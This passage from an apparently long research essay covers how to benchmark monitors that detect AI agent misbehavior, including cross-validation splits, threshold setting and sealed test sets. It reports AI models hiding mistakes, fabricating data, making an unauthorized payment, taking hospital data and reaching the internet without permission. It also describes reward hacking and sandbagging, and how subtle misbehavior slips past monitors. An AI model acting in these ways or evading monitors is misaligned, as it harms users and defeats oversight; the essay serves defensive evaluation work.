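Yang and colleagues also tested whether training on easily collected misbehavior helps a monitor catch subtler kinds. They built a separate corpus of 153,581 items and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, on either all of it or one part at a time. The corpus shares no solutions or reasoning traces with the benchmark, but they collected both by the same principles. Testing a monitor on the category it was trained on is therefore much like using a random split, while testing it on another category is closer to leave-one-type-out.

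Training a monitor on safety violations in code reduced its miss rate for that category from 59% to zero, with a false positive rate of 3%. The same monitor missed 86% of specification gaming in code. Training on sycophantic answers to questions seemed to transfer much better, with low miss rates in almost every category, but the false positive rate was between 64% and 93%. On 10,000 benign runs a day, that would mean at least 6,400 false alarms.

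Training on the full corpus lowered false positive rates overall and improved detection of safety violations. But it made the monitor worse at detecting specification gaming, the hardest category, which Yang and colleagues describe as unseen. The monitor missed 70% of these cases, compared with 49% before any fine-tuning.

Training usually helped in Quan and colleagues' experiment, but their held-out sources shared kinds of cheating with the training data. Yang and colleagues changed the kind of misbehavior between training and testing. Still, the fine-tuning results come from a single four-billion-parameter model, and a larger one might transfer better.

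### MALT and what it holds back

MALT is closer to what a company's monitor reads. Its 10,919 transcripts show 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. METR released only the 7,179 transcripts whose tasks were already public, partly to keep a held-out set. The other 3,740 cover 234 tasks, and 56 of the 86 task families have no public transcripts. A monitor developed on the public part and scored on the rest would be tested on new tasks, but presumably not on new failure types.

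METR's reviewers confirmed at least one labelled behavior in 1,676 transcripts, but 1,505 of these came from models that METR had prompted to sandbag in various ways. The other 171 were unprompted and mostly show reward hacking. Holding out sandbagging therefore also holds out a method of collecting transcripts, so a lower detection rate could be due to the new failure type or to the collection method.

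To find the natural cases, METR looked for anomalous scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and used some automated classification. It then reviewed the reward-hacking runs by hand. This search could easily have missed a hack that earned an ordinary score and whose transcript contained none of the keywords. METR estimates that 6% of the 8,229 transcripts it presumes benign without having reviewed them are mislabeled. That is about 490 transcripts, nearly three times the number of natural failures in the dataset.

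On the reviewed transcripts, the best monitors had an AUC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a 5% false positive rate, they caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. METR used one prompt for all the monitors and did not refine it, so prompt tuning contributed little to these scores. But METR says the prompted examples are often obvious, and it doesn't consider a strong score on MALT sufficient evidence that a monitor would detect real risks.

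SHADE-Arena, the set of sabotage tests that Hollinsworth and colleagues used, also holds out some of its tasks.

The table compares these benchmarks with *RH-Detect*, the reward-hacking collection by Quan and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Items | Failure types | Environments | Generating models | Held-out unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMonitor-Bench, prompted monitors | 3,010 | Safety violations, sycophancy, specification gaming | Question answering, coding, reasoning | At least five, plus existing datasets | None |
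| AutoMonitor-Bench, fine-tuned monitor | 153,581 for training, 3,010 for testing | Same three categories | Same | Collected in much the same way | Solutions, and in some tests a category |
| MALT | 10,919 | Reward hacking, sandbagging, giving up early, others | 403 software and research tasks | 21 | Tasks |
| *RH-Detect*, prompted monitors | 5,021 | Reward hacking | Short exchanges and agents using tools | Many, including some from MALT | None, though other tests hold out source datasets |

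Only the fine-tuning experiment holds out categories of misbehavior, and three categories are too few to forecast performance on a fourth. The interval given earlier for a new type uses a multiplier t from a t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of types. With 12 types (10 degrees of freedom), t is 2.23. With three (one degree of freedom), t is 12.7, and the interval would cover practically every possible detection rate.

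AutoMonitor-Bench could support a better test without new data. Yang and colleagues built its specification-gaming items from fourteen narrower types, such as hardcoding an answer or putting short-term results first, with an average of about 31 pairs per type. A benchmark builder could hold out each type in turn, though all fourteen would still reflect the habits of the people who wrote the hints.

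### What builders fit without training

When builders choose a prompted monitor's wording, examples, input material, threshold and underlying model, they fit it to the cases they look at. Leave-one-type-out testing protects against inflated scores from these choices only if builders make them again in every round without looking at the held-out failure type.

In METR's tests, monitors that couldn't see the agents' written reasoning were worse at detecting sandbagging but detected reward hacking almost as well. Someone who built a monitor using only reward-hacking transcripts might leave out the reasoning to save money, which would make the monitor worse at detecting sandbagging.

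The threshold is a partial exception. If builders set it to give a 5% false positive rate, they use only benign transcripts, so holding out a failure type doesn't test that choice. To test it, they would need to hold out a source of benign transcripts. They may also have few thresholds to choose from. METR asked its monitors for scores from 0 to 10, but many rarely used the numbers in between. If a monitor gives 8% of benign runs a 10, any threshold that flags some runs will have a false positive rate of at least 8%.

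Choosing among models and methods is also a form of fitting. *No One Monitor Fits All* compares five models, each using five monitoring strategies, on two kinds of agent task. The best strategy depended on both the model and the task. For GPT-5, reading the transcript directly was enough, while GPT-4o's AUC rose by 0.31 with "blind debate", in which a judge sees two debaters' arguments but not the transcript. If a team tries all 25 combinations and reports the best one, that combination's score may be high partly by chance.

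Suppose a team has two candidate monitors and three failure types, with these detection rates:

| Held-out type | Monitor A | Monitor B | Better on the other two types | Score recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming a test | 80% | 60% | B | 60% |
| Sandbagging | 75% | 65% | B | 65% |
| Exceeding permissions | 30% | 70% | A | 30% |

If the team picks the monitor with the higher overall average, it picks B and reports 65%. If it instead chooses separately in each round, using only the other two types, the average is about 52%. This second method is called nested cross-validation, and its figure is the better estimate of how well the team's way of choosing would work on a new type. For prompted monitors, it takes almost no extra compute, because the team can run each candidate on each transcript once and reuse the stored scores in every round. The team needs new runs only if it changes a prompt.

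However the benchmark is divided, the underlying model may already have read about a form of cheating, or even the benchmark itself, in its original training. METR's unreleased tasks reduce this risk, as does the plan by Yang and colleagues to review each request for their data, but neither can make a widely discussed failure type new to the model. To test the model on a new type, the builders need failures that people discovered after its training data ends.

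### Synthetic attacks and cases employees notice

AI companies test their own monitors on cases that are not in any public benchmark, and GovAI describes two kinds. OpenAI and Anthropic write synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing harmful actions that a misaligned agent might take, and check whether their monitors flag them. OpenAI also checks its monitor against transcripts that employees flagged independently, and reports that the monitor catches all of them.

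Synthetic attacks and the failures that employees flag in deployment are both selected samples. Somebody has to think of each synthetic attack, so a collection of them can't include failures that nobody has imagined. Employees can flag surprising failures, but only those they notice. Suppose agents misbehave in 100 runs, obviously in 30 and subtly in 70, and employees flag 15 of the obvious cases and none of the subtle ones. A monitor that catches all 30 obvious cases and 14 of the subtle ones catches 100% of the cases that employees flagged but only 44% of the misbehavior.

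OpenAI also looks for failures in ordinary ChatGPT conversations by having AI models find those in which the user's mood worsened and consider whether ChatGPT caused this. This could reveal problems that no employee had thought to look for, but it is likely to miss failures that users don't notice.

A monitor's detection rate on synthetic attacks also says little about the rest of the process. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these attacks but not how many reach a human, because later filters can discard flagged transcripts. The chance that a company catches an attack is roughly:

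share of runs monitored × share of attacks flagged × share kept by later filters × share escalated by reviewers

Each share after the first applies only to the attacks remaining after the previous step. If the four shares were 90%, 90%, 60% and 80%, the company would catch about 39% of attacks, even though its monitor flags 90% of those it reads. GovAI recommends reporting these shares and the time between an attack and its detection.

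### What later discoveries could test

OpenAI now publishes reports of its agents' misbehavior. The first six under its new disclosure framework, released in September 2026, described attempts to conceal mistakes, fabricate data and act without permission, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. By mid-October there were 19 cases, according to Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most dated from May or June, and months passed before OpenAI found them or made them public. In one, a model made an unauthorized payment on June 26 from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out in September.

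Delays like this are bad for safety but useful for testing. The wallet case would be a fair test of any monitor built in July, because its builders could not have used the case. A set of such cases could show whether detection rates on synthetic attacks, or in leave-one-type-out tests, predict detection rates on real failures.

Researchers could also use such a record to test some of the reasoning in companies' safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, among other things, that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This argument relies on the exchangeability assumption, applied to models instead of failure types. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. Researchers could build a monitor using only the failures of earlier models and check whether it catches those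 later discovered in newer models.

Public evidence may make a company's monitoring look stronger than it is. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used the internal version of Anthropic's risk report to write *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They thought the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A test based only on published incidents could likewise be too easy.

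There are also few incidents to test on. If a monitor caught 15 of OpenAI's 19 cases, its detection rate would be 79%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 54% to 94%. Even that interval assumes the 19 cases are independent, but incidents can share a cause. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. All four occurred in evaluations built by the same partner, where a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. For testing a monitor, they are more like one block than four separate failures.

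### Freezing the monitor

In a time-ordered split, the builders freeze the monitor on a set date and score it on failures discovered afterwards. They have to freeze the prompt, examples, threshold and underlying model, because a newer model may have been trained on reports of the incidents. Once the builders have looked at the results, they can use those failures to develop the next version, which then needs a test set of failures discovered later. They could repeat this every few months and report each version's score.

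OpenAI's experience with a model built to work alone for long periods shows why the order matters. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed failures that OpenAI's earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and used those failures to develop new evaluations and a monitor that follows an agent's whole trajectory. It then reran a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity.

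Rerunning past failures is a reasonable check on whether a repair worked, but it poorly predicts performance on new failure types because those same failures guided the repair. OpenAI also acknowledges that a rerun may not reproduce the misbehavior, since the model acts partly at random and the reconstructed environments are imperfect. Scoring the stored transcripts would avoid this problem, but only a rerun can show what happens after OpenAI's monitor pauses an agent mid-task.

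Builders also have to choose whether to split cases by date of occurrence or date of discovery. The wallet payment happened before July 1, but OpenAI discovered it later. For a monitor frozen on July 1, splitting by date of discovery puts the case in the test set, while splitting by date of occurrence would allow it in the training set, even though builders couldn't have included it at the time. The date of discovery is therefore the right one for testing a monitor on failures its builders didn't know about. To test it on more advanced agents, they would need failures that occurred after the freeze. In either case, a later failure may belong to an old type, so builders should score new and familiar types separately.

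Malware detection researchers faced much the same problem earlier. In *TESSERACT* (2019), Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues showed that classifiers for Android malware could score very well under random cross-validation and then do worse on later apps. For a fair test, they required that all the training apps be older than the test apps, that the malicious and harmless apps in each test period come from the same time, and that the test set contain a realistic share of malware.

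The second condition matters because a classifier can do well by recognizing signs of an app's age if the malicious apps are newer than the harmless ones. A monitor benchmark could have the same flaw if it combined recent incidents with benign transcripts from an older model, because the monitor might learn to recognize the newer model's writing. Each new incident should therefore come with benign transcripts from the same model and period. The analogy is limited because malware authors deliberately change their programs to escape detection, while many agent failures may not be attempts to evade the monitor.

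### Failures missing from the record

An incident record contains only the failures that somebody found, so how each failure was found affects what it can test. If the monitor itself found a failure, counting that failure as a success for the monitor is circular. Builders should score the monitor on failures found in other ways, such as by an audit or an outside complaint, and report how each one was found.

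Some methods of finding cases favour conspicuous ones. Forlini reports that in the wallet case, and in another in which a model downloaded 24 years of hospital data without permission, the models' written reasoning included doubts about whether the action was allowed or ethical. A search for such doubts could find both cases but would miss an agent that did the same thing without writing any doubts down. A monitor that relies on written doubts would therefore do better on the resulting record than in use.

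Large searches can miss incidents too. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only after noticing in August that the search had missed a set of transcripts. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and a first pass selected 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude. That search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is fairly good evidence about unauthorized internet access, but the first pass looked for signs such as web addresses, so it would probably have missed an agent that sabotaged its work offline.

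Delays in discovery can also create false trends. Suppose agents misbehave ten times every month, and investigators find 20% of cases within a month and 60% within four months. A list compiled in October would contain six cases from June but only two from September, even though the rate of misbehavior hadn't changed. The concentration of OpenAI's cases in May and June may partly reflect such delays. Expanded monitoring can have the opposite effect, making misbehavior appear to increase, and OpenAI says it has extended its misalignment monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic.

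Ecologists can estimate how many animals they haven't seen by surveying a population twice:

estimated total = (number found first × number found second) / number found both times

A company might try this with its monitor and its employees. In the earlier example, the monitor found 44 of the 100 cases, and the employees found 15, all of which the monitor also found. The formula gives 44 × 15/15, or 44, which implies that the monitor missed nothing, when it actually missed 56. The method assumes that the two searches are independent, but obvious cases are easier for both to find.

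Reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts would uncover some of the missing cases if reviewers could recognize them, but they sometimes couldn't recognize sandbagging. METR warns that a capable agent could perform like a weaker model, so that no single transcript looks wrong and only a comparison across many tasks might reveal the pattern.

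## A worked partition for a monitor benchmark

The example below turns this evidence into a procedure for an invented benchmark, with made-up counts and scores. That spatial methods apply to transcripts is still an inference.

### Stating the deployment question

Builders should write down what they want to measure before splitting a benchmark, because different splits measure different things. On a page about a data-splitting tool, the German research association Helmholtz advises that the split should reflect what the model will face in use. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) likewise recommends setting aside a test set that matches the intended use before doing anything else.

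Suppose a company's agents complete about 1,000 runs a day in eight environments, such as a code repository, a spreadsheet and a customer database. The company will probably add a ninth environment soon. Its reviewers can handle about 50 false alarms a day, so the monitor can flag about 5% of benign runs. The company wants to know what share of misbehaving runs the monitor would catch over the next six months, including runs with kinds of misbehavior that nobody has recorded.

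Its benchmark covers 12 failure types in four families:

| Family | Failure types |
|---|---|
| Gaming a check | Editing the tests, hardcoding answers, exploiting a scoring bug |
| Exceeding permissions | Using credentials it came across, changing files outside the task, contacting outside systems |
| Concealment | Deleting logs, fabricating results, reporting unfinished work as finished |
| Sandbagging | Planting errors, quitting early with an excuse, withholding a known solution |

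Each type has six prompt templates, and the builders keep two transcripts from each template in every environment. That makes 12 transcripts of misbehavior for each type in each environment, or 1,152 in all.

Every template also has a benign twin, in which the agent does something that looks similar but is allowed. If the agent in the original template edits a test to make its own code pass, the twin might be a run in which the user asked it to fix a faulty test. The twins add 144 benign transcripts per environment, or 1,152 in total. Without them, the monitor could learn to flag every edit to a test file, much as Akhi's classifier learned to flag every encoded prompt.

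### Recording the groups and removing near-copies

For each transcript, the builders record the failure type, environment, generating model, template and date of discovery. They label each benign twin with the template of its misbehaving counterpart and the failure type it imitates.

These records show whether the effect of one factor could be mistaken for the effect of another. If a single model had produced all the sandbagging, as in MALT's prompted runs, holding out sandbagging would also hold out that model. The invented benchmark avoids this by using four models equally in every combination of type and environment. A classifier given only the environment, model and template should then do no better than chance at telling misbehaving transcripts from benign ones.

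A transcript can also show two failure types, such as editing the tests and then deleting the logs. When the builders hold out log deletion, they should remove such a transcript from the training set even if its main label is test editing. One split in the materials study uses a similarly strict rule, moving a whole group of materials to the test set if any member exceeds an energy threshold. In the invented benchmark, each misbehaving transcript shows only one type, which keeps the counts simple.

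Next, the builders remove near-copies. They first strip out text that every transcript from an environment contains, such as tool descriptions, because it would make unrelated runs look alike. They then compare the remaining text and keep one transcript from each set of near-copies. A misbehaving transcript and its benign twin may differ by only a few lines, but the builders should keep both and put them on the same side of every split. This step leaves the benchmark's 2,304 transcripts.

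### Choosing which failures to hold out

The builders can now divide the misbehaving transcripts in several ways:

| Held out in each round | Rounds | Training | Test | Discarded | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One template of every type | 6 | 960 | 192 | 0 | Detection of known types in new wording |
| One type | 12 | 1,056 | 96 | 0 | Detection of a new type in a known family |
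| One family | 4 | 864 | 288 | 0 | Detection of a new family |
| One environment | 8 | 1,008 | 144 | 0 | Detection of known types in a new environment |
| One type and one environment | 96 | 924 | 12 | 216 | Detection of a new type in a new environment |

If the builders hold out only test editing, the monitor still trains on hardcoded answers and scoring bugs. Leave-one-family-out removes all three from training, so it is the harder test. Stock found that block size mattered more than any other choice about blocks, and the nearest equivalent here is holding out whole families instead of single types.

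The split in the last row leaves out transcripts that share only the type or only the environment with the test cases. Suppose the builders hold out test editing and the spreadsheet environment. The 12 transcripts of test editing in spreadsheets form the test set. Training on the 84 transcripts of test editing elsewhere would expose the monitor to the held-out type, and training on the 132 spreadsheet transcripts of other types would expose it to the held-out environment. The builders don't test on these 216 transcripts either, because that would measure how the monitor does when only the type or only the environment is new.

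Twelve test transcripts give a very imprecise score for any one combination, but every misbehaving transcript is tested once over the 96 rounds, so the average uses all 1,152. The builders could save time by holding out a family together with two environments, which takes only 16 rounds. Each round would train on 648 transcripts, test on 72 and discard 432, and the score would apply to new families instead of new types.

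Real benchmarks are rarely this even, so the builders should count the cases in each fold before they train anything. blockCV can print these counts. Its tutorial leaves out each of ten sites in turn, and one test fold has 86 records of a species while two others have three each.

Leave-one-family-out trains on only 75% of the misbehaving transcripts, whereas Brenning and Suesse suggest keeping at least about 80% of the training sample when generating test tasks with buffers. To check how much the smaller training set lowers the score, the builders can randomly remove a tenth of the template split's training transcripts and repeat that split. This leaves 864 transcripts, the same number as leave-one-family-out.

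### When the families are arbitrary

The four families are as arbitrary as any other taxonomy of failures. Fabricating results, for example, might belong with gaming a check instead of concealment. The builders should therefore try several groupings, such as by the agent's apparent aim and by the actions it takes, and report the new-family score for each. If the scores range from 0.42 to 0.48, the choice of grouping hardly matters, but if they range from 0.20 to 0.70, a single figure would be misleading and the builders should give the range.

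Builders can also group transcripts by measured similarity, using DataSAIL, a tool from molecular biology. *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* (Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina, 2025) addresses a problem much like that of near-copies in a monitor benchmark. Models that predict whether two proteins interact can score very well on random splits but little better than chance on proteins unlike those in the training set. DataSAIL assigns items to folds so that similar items stay together. It works on any data for which the user can supply a similarity between items, so it could also split transcripts.

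The tool first groups the items into clusters, then looks for the assignment of clusters to folds with the least leakage:

L = Σ sim(A, B) × n_A × n_B, over all pairs of clusters in different folds

Here sim(A, B) is the similarity of clusters A and B, and n_A and n_B are the numbers of items in them. Suppose four clusters have ten transcripts each. A and B have a similarity of 0.8, C and D have 0.7, and every other pair has 0.1. Putting A and B in one fold and C and D in the other separates four pairs, each with a similarity of 0.1, so L is 4 × 0.1 × 10 × 10, or 40. Putting A with C and B with D separates both similar pairs and raises L to 170.

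Joeres and colleagues prove that finding the best assignment is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every large dataset. Clustering first makes the problem small enough for standard optimization software. In their tests on a set of molecules, about 50 clusters gave good splits, and more than 150 brought no improvement.

The user can also require every fold to have about the same share of each class. For a monitor benchmark, the classes would be misbehaving and benign. If misbehaving transcripts resemble one another more than they resemble benign ones, a tool that only minimized leakage might put most of the misbehaving ones in one fold.

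DataSAIL can also split data in two directions at once, for example by drug and by protein. It discards a measurement if its drug and protein end up in different folds, just as the invented benchmark discards 216 transcripts. On one dataset of drugs and proteins, every model that Joeres and colleagues tested did much worse on this kind of split than on any other.

Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2026), in *Addendum*, compared DataSAIL's splits with those that came with published datasets. DataSAIL's splits had less leakage on all 14 datasets in one collection, but most of the recommended splits there were random, so this is not a demanding comparison. They also had less leakage than two splits that other teams had designed to limit leakage between proteins and drugs. But on a dataset of interacting proteins, the original team's split had about half as much leakage as DataSAIL's (0.0068 against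 0.0140). These comparisons use the same measure of leakage that DataSAIL minimizes, which presumably favours DataSAIL.

The results support using DataSAIL to check the builders' families, not to replace them. Because text similarity may mostly reflect the agent's task, the builders should look at which types and environments each cluster contains. If the clusters mostly follow environments, holding them out repeats the environment split. One possible remedy is to compare short descriptions of what the agent did wrong, with tool and file names removed.

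Joeres and colleagues warn that DataSAIL's splits give overly pessimistic scores when future data will resemble the training data. Leave-one-family-out scores will likewise be too pessimistic if most future misbehavior is of known types, so the builders also need the template split.

### Blocks for benign transcripts

Honest transcripts need to be blocked as well as misbehaving ones, even though builders worry more about new failures. A company's agents will also do new kinds of honest work, and a monitor may flag it because it is unfamiliar.

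In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of test emails from the Enron collection when other emails from that collection were in its training set, and 17.4% when the whole collection was held out. A benchmark that split its benign prompts randomly would not have shown this increase.

David and colleagues report a more extreme case, with data closer to what an agent monitor reads. One of their 13 entirely benign datasets, APIGen-MT, consists of long exchanges in which a model uses tools. When they held it out of training, all five of their probe designs wrongly flagged 97% to 100% of it. The training set still included another benign tool-use dataset, which was evidently not enough to prevent these errors. When they held out that second dataset instead, three designs flagged 78% to nearly 100% of it and the other two flagged less than 1%.

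In the invented benchmark, the builders hold out benign twins along with the failures they imitate. Each leave-one-type-out split therefore has 1,056 benign transcripts for training and 96 for testing, the same numbers as for misbehaving transcripts. If the twins of test editing stayed in the training set without the misbehaving versions, the monitor would see only innocent edits to tests. It might learn that such edits are always harmless, which would make the detection rate too low an estimate for a new failure type, because nobody would have written twins for that type.

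The same reasoning applies to environments. If the builders held out the benign spreadsheet transcripts but trained on the misbehaving ones, the monitor could learn to treat spreadsheets as a sign of misbehavior. It would then catch more failures in spreadsheet transcripts and raise more false alarms, and neither rate would measure how well it recognizes misbehavior. The environment split avoids this by holding out both classes, which leaves 1,008 transcripts of each for training and 144 of each for testing.

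David and Fomin (2026) handle benign prompts differently in *Prompted to Discriminate*. They hold out attack datasets one at a time but compare the attacks in each with one shared pool of benign prompts. This gives them comparable AUCs for all nine datasets that contain attacks, even though only four have benign prompts of their own. A shared pool is a sensible way to compare detection across attacks, but it can't show how the false positive rate varies between environments, so the company would still need the environment split.

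### Tuning inside the training folds

The builders have, say, 25 monitors to choose from, each a different combination of underlying model and prompting strategy. To keep the choice from inflating the score, they use nested cross-validation, as *RobustModelMaker* (2026) recommends.

For the first outer round, they set test editing aside, choose the candidate with the best leave-one-type-out average on the other 11 types, retrain it on all 11 and evaluate it once on test editing. If the 25 candidates are trained classifiers, repeating this for all 12 types requires 12 × 11 × 25, or 3,300, inner training runs.

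Half of these training runs are repeats, because leaving out test editing in the outer round and log deletion in the inner round gives the same ten training types as leaving them out in the opposite order. Reusing such runs reduces the number to 1,650. The builders need only 150 runs if they use families as blocks, and none for prompted monitors.

The inner folds could also be random. The outer score would still be valid because the outer failure type plays no part in the choice, but random folds would affect which candidate the builders choose. *mlr3spatiotempcv* (2021), a paper on a software package for spatial data, recommends using the same kind of blocks in both loops so that tuning selects for the ability the builders want.

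Schratz, Muenchow and colleagues (2018) give the same advice in *Performance evaluation and hyperparameter tuning of statistical and machine-learning models*. They predicted a fungal disease in 926 pine trees in northern Spain. With blocks, a random forest had an AUC of 0.699 and a regression model with smooth curves had 0.708. With random folds, the scores rose to about 0.91 and 0.88. A team using random folds would have chosen the random forest for an advantage that disappeared in new places.

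More recent evidence suggests that blocked tuning may not help much when the candidates are similar. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, trained one type of image classifier with 64 different settings for each of 14 target domains. One method chose the setting with the best score on a random part of the training domains. The other took the 16 best settings by that measure, then chose among them by holding out each training domain in turn, favouring settings that scored high and consistently across those domains. On the target domains, the second method was better by an average of 0.097 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to 0.960. It did better in five domains and worse in nine.

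Zaveri's candidates were all versions of one network, whereas Schratz and colleagues compared different kinds of model. A company choosing between a small trained classifier and a prompted language model is making a comparison closer to Schratz's. It should probably use blocked inner folds, but shouldn't expect them to produce a much better monitor.

After the outer rounds, the builders use the same tuning procedure on all 12 types to train the monitor they will ship. The held-out scores may underestimate this monitor's performance because it has trained on more types than any monitor tested. The builders can estimate the difference by also training on fewer types. Suppose the average detection rate on a held-out type is 0.66 after training on five types, 0.72 after eight and 0.75 after eleven. The last three types added one percentage point each on average, so a twelfth would probably add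 about one more. Leaving out a family removes a quarter of the families, so the new-family score could be further below what the shipped monitor would achieve.

### Setting the threshold

The company can't choose a separate threshold for a failure type or environment it hasn't seen, so the builders should set the threshold on the training environments and apply it unchanged to the new environment. David and colleagues also keep the threshold fixed when they hold out datasets. They argue that adjusting it for each dataset would test the probe together with a calibration step that needs data from the new source.

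With spreadsheets held out, the builders have 1,008 benign transcripts from the other seven environments. For a prompted monitor, they choose a threshold that flags about 50 of these, or 5%. They then count how many of the 144 benign spreadsheet transcripts the monitor flags at that threshold. If it flags seven, the false positive rate is 4.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 10%.

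A trained classifier usually gives low scores to benign transcripts it has trained on, so a threshold based on those would be too low. The builders could therefore reserve two of the seven environments for setting the threshold and train on the other five. The threshold would then depend on the roughly 14 highest-scoring of 288 benign transcripts.

The builders could instead keep all seven for training and combine benign scores from the inner folds, but those scores come from different monitors and may not share a scale. David and colleagues found that one of their probe designs had an average AUC of 0.844 within held-out datasets, but only 0.747 when they pooled the scores. For the same reason, the builders should calculate the AUC within each round and then average the results.

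Next, they compare the environments. Suppose the monitor flags six of the 144 benign transcripts in each of seven environments, and 72 in the eighth. The overall false positive rate is 114/1,152, or 9.9%, but the rate is 4.2% in each of the first seven environments and 50% in the eighth. The company should find out why the eighth is different before it adds another environment.

Measuring detection at a stricter threshold would require more benign transcripts. David and Fomin report detection at a false positive rate of 1%, which they consider closer to how companies run such detectors. In the invented benchmark, 1% of an environment's benign transcripts is between one and two transcripts, so the builders couldn't measure that rate for a single environment. Benign transcripts are easier to add than the other kind because most of a company's ordinary runs are presumably benign, but reviewers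 would have to check at least those the monitor flags.

### Combining the scores by expected use

Suppose the monitor detects 95% of misbehavior in the template split, 75% in leave-one-type-out and 45% in leave-one-family-out. If the company expects 80% of future misbehavior to be of known types, 15% to be of new types in known families and 5% to come from new families, its expected detection rate is:

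0.80 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.895

If it expects shares of 50%, 30% and 20% instead, the result is:

0.50 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.79

The expected miss rate for the same monitor doubles from 10.5% to 21%. This calculation applies Brenning and Suesse's weighting idea to three broad classes of task. It assumes that held-out types and families are fair substitutes for new ones. The company also has to know each class's share, which it can't get from the benchmark. Brenning and Suesse name rare extreme events as a case where the target distribution is hard to specify, and misbehavior from new families may well be such a case.

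The company could count how many of last year's incidents belonged to types that nobody had recorded when the year began. That count would probably be too low, because unfamiliar failures are harder to find. Calculating the combined score for several plausible sets of shares is safer than relying on one.

The builders should always report the three detection rates separately, because very different monitors can have the same combined score. A second monitor might detect 99% of known types, 66% of new types in known families and only 8% of new families. With shares of 80%, 15% and 5%, its combined score is also 0.895. With the other shares, it gets about 0.71, compared with 0.79 for the first monitor. A company that saw only the first combined score would have no reason to prefer either monitor.

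An average can also hide a failure within one of the three classes. David and Fomin appended a short instruction to each prompt before their probe read the model's activations. Telling the model to read the message carefully barely changed the average AUC on Llama-3.1-8B, but it raised the AUC on some attack datasets and lowered it from 83 to 63 points on another. In the invented benchmark, the new-family score of 0.45 might be the average of 0.20, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70. The builders should list all four scores, especially since an average over four families is very uncertain however many transcripts each contains.

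The shares are based on the number of failures, not the harm they do. If each failure from a new family did ten times as much harm as any other failure, the weights 80, 15 and 5 would become 80, 15 and 50. The monitor would still catch 89.5% of the failures, but those would account for about 76% of the expected harm.

### Keeping some failure types sealed

Nested cross-validation protects the score only if the builders run it once. In practice, they will see that the monitor misses log deletion, rewrite the prompt and run everything again. After twenty revisions, all 12 types have influenced the monitor, even though each was formally held out in every round.

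Zaveri dealt with this by developing the selection rule on two image datasets, looking freely at the results on their target domains, and then fixing the rule before any training or testing on two further datasets. Choosing from the shortlist by held-out domains guaranteed a score on those domains at least as good as the ordinary choice's, so that score was not evidence that the rule worked. Only the two further datasets could provide that evidence, and Zaveri found no reliable gain on them.

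The company could similarly collect three more failure types, one from each of three existing families, and seal them. Ideally, a separate team would write the templates, and the monitor's builders would not know which types that team had chosen. The company would open the sealed set only when a monitor was ready to ship, with its prompt, threshold and underlying model fixed.

Three sealed types are too few for a precise estimate, but they can reveal a serious problem. Suppose the monitor does worse on all three than it did on any of the 12 working types when that type was held out. If the sealed types were exchangeable with the working ones and repeated tuning had not inflated the scores, the chance of this would be about 1 in 455, since there are 455 ways to choose three types from 15. The company should distrust the leave-one-type-out score of 0.75, although it wouldn't know whether repeated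 tuning or harder sealed types caused the gap.

Once the builders have seen the results, the three types join the working set. Failures with recorded discovery dates after the monitor was frozen can replace them in the sealed set. If few new types are discovered, the company will have to open its sealed sets less often, perhaps only before a major release.
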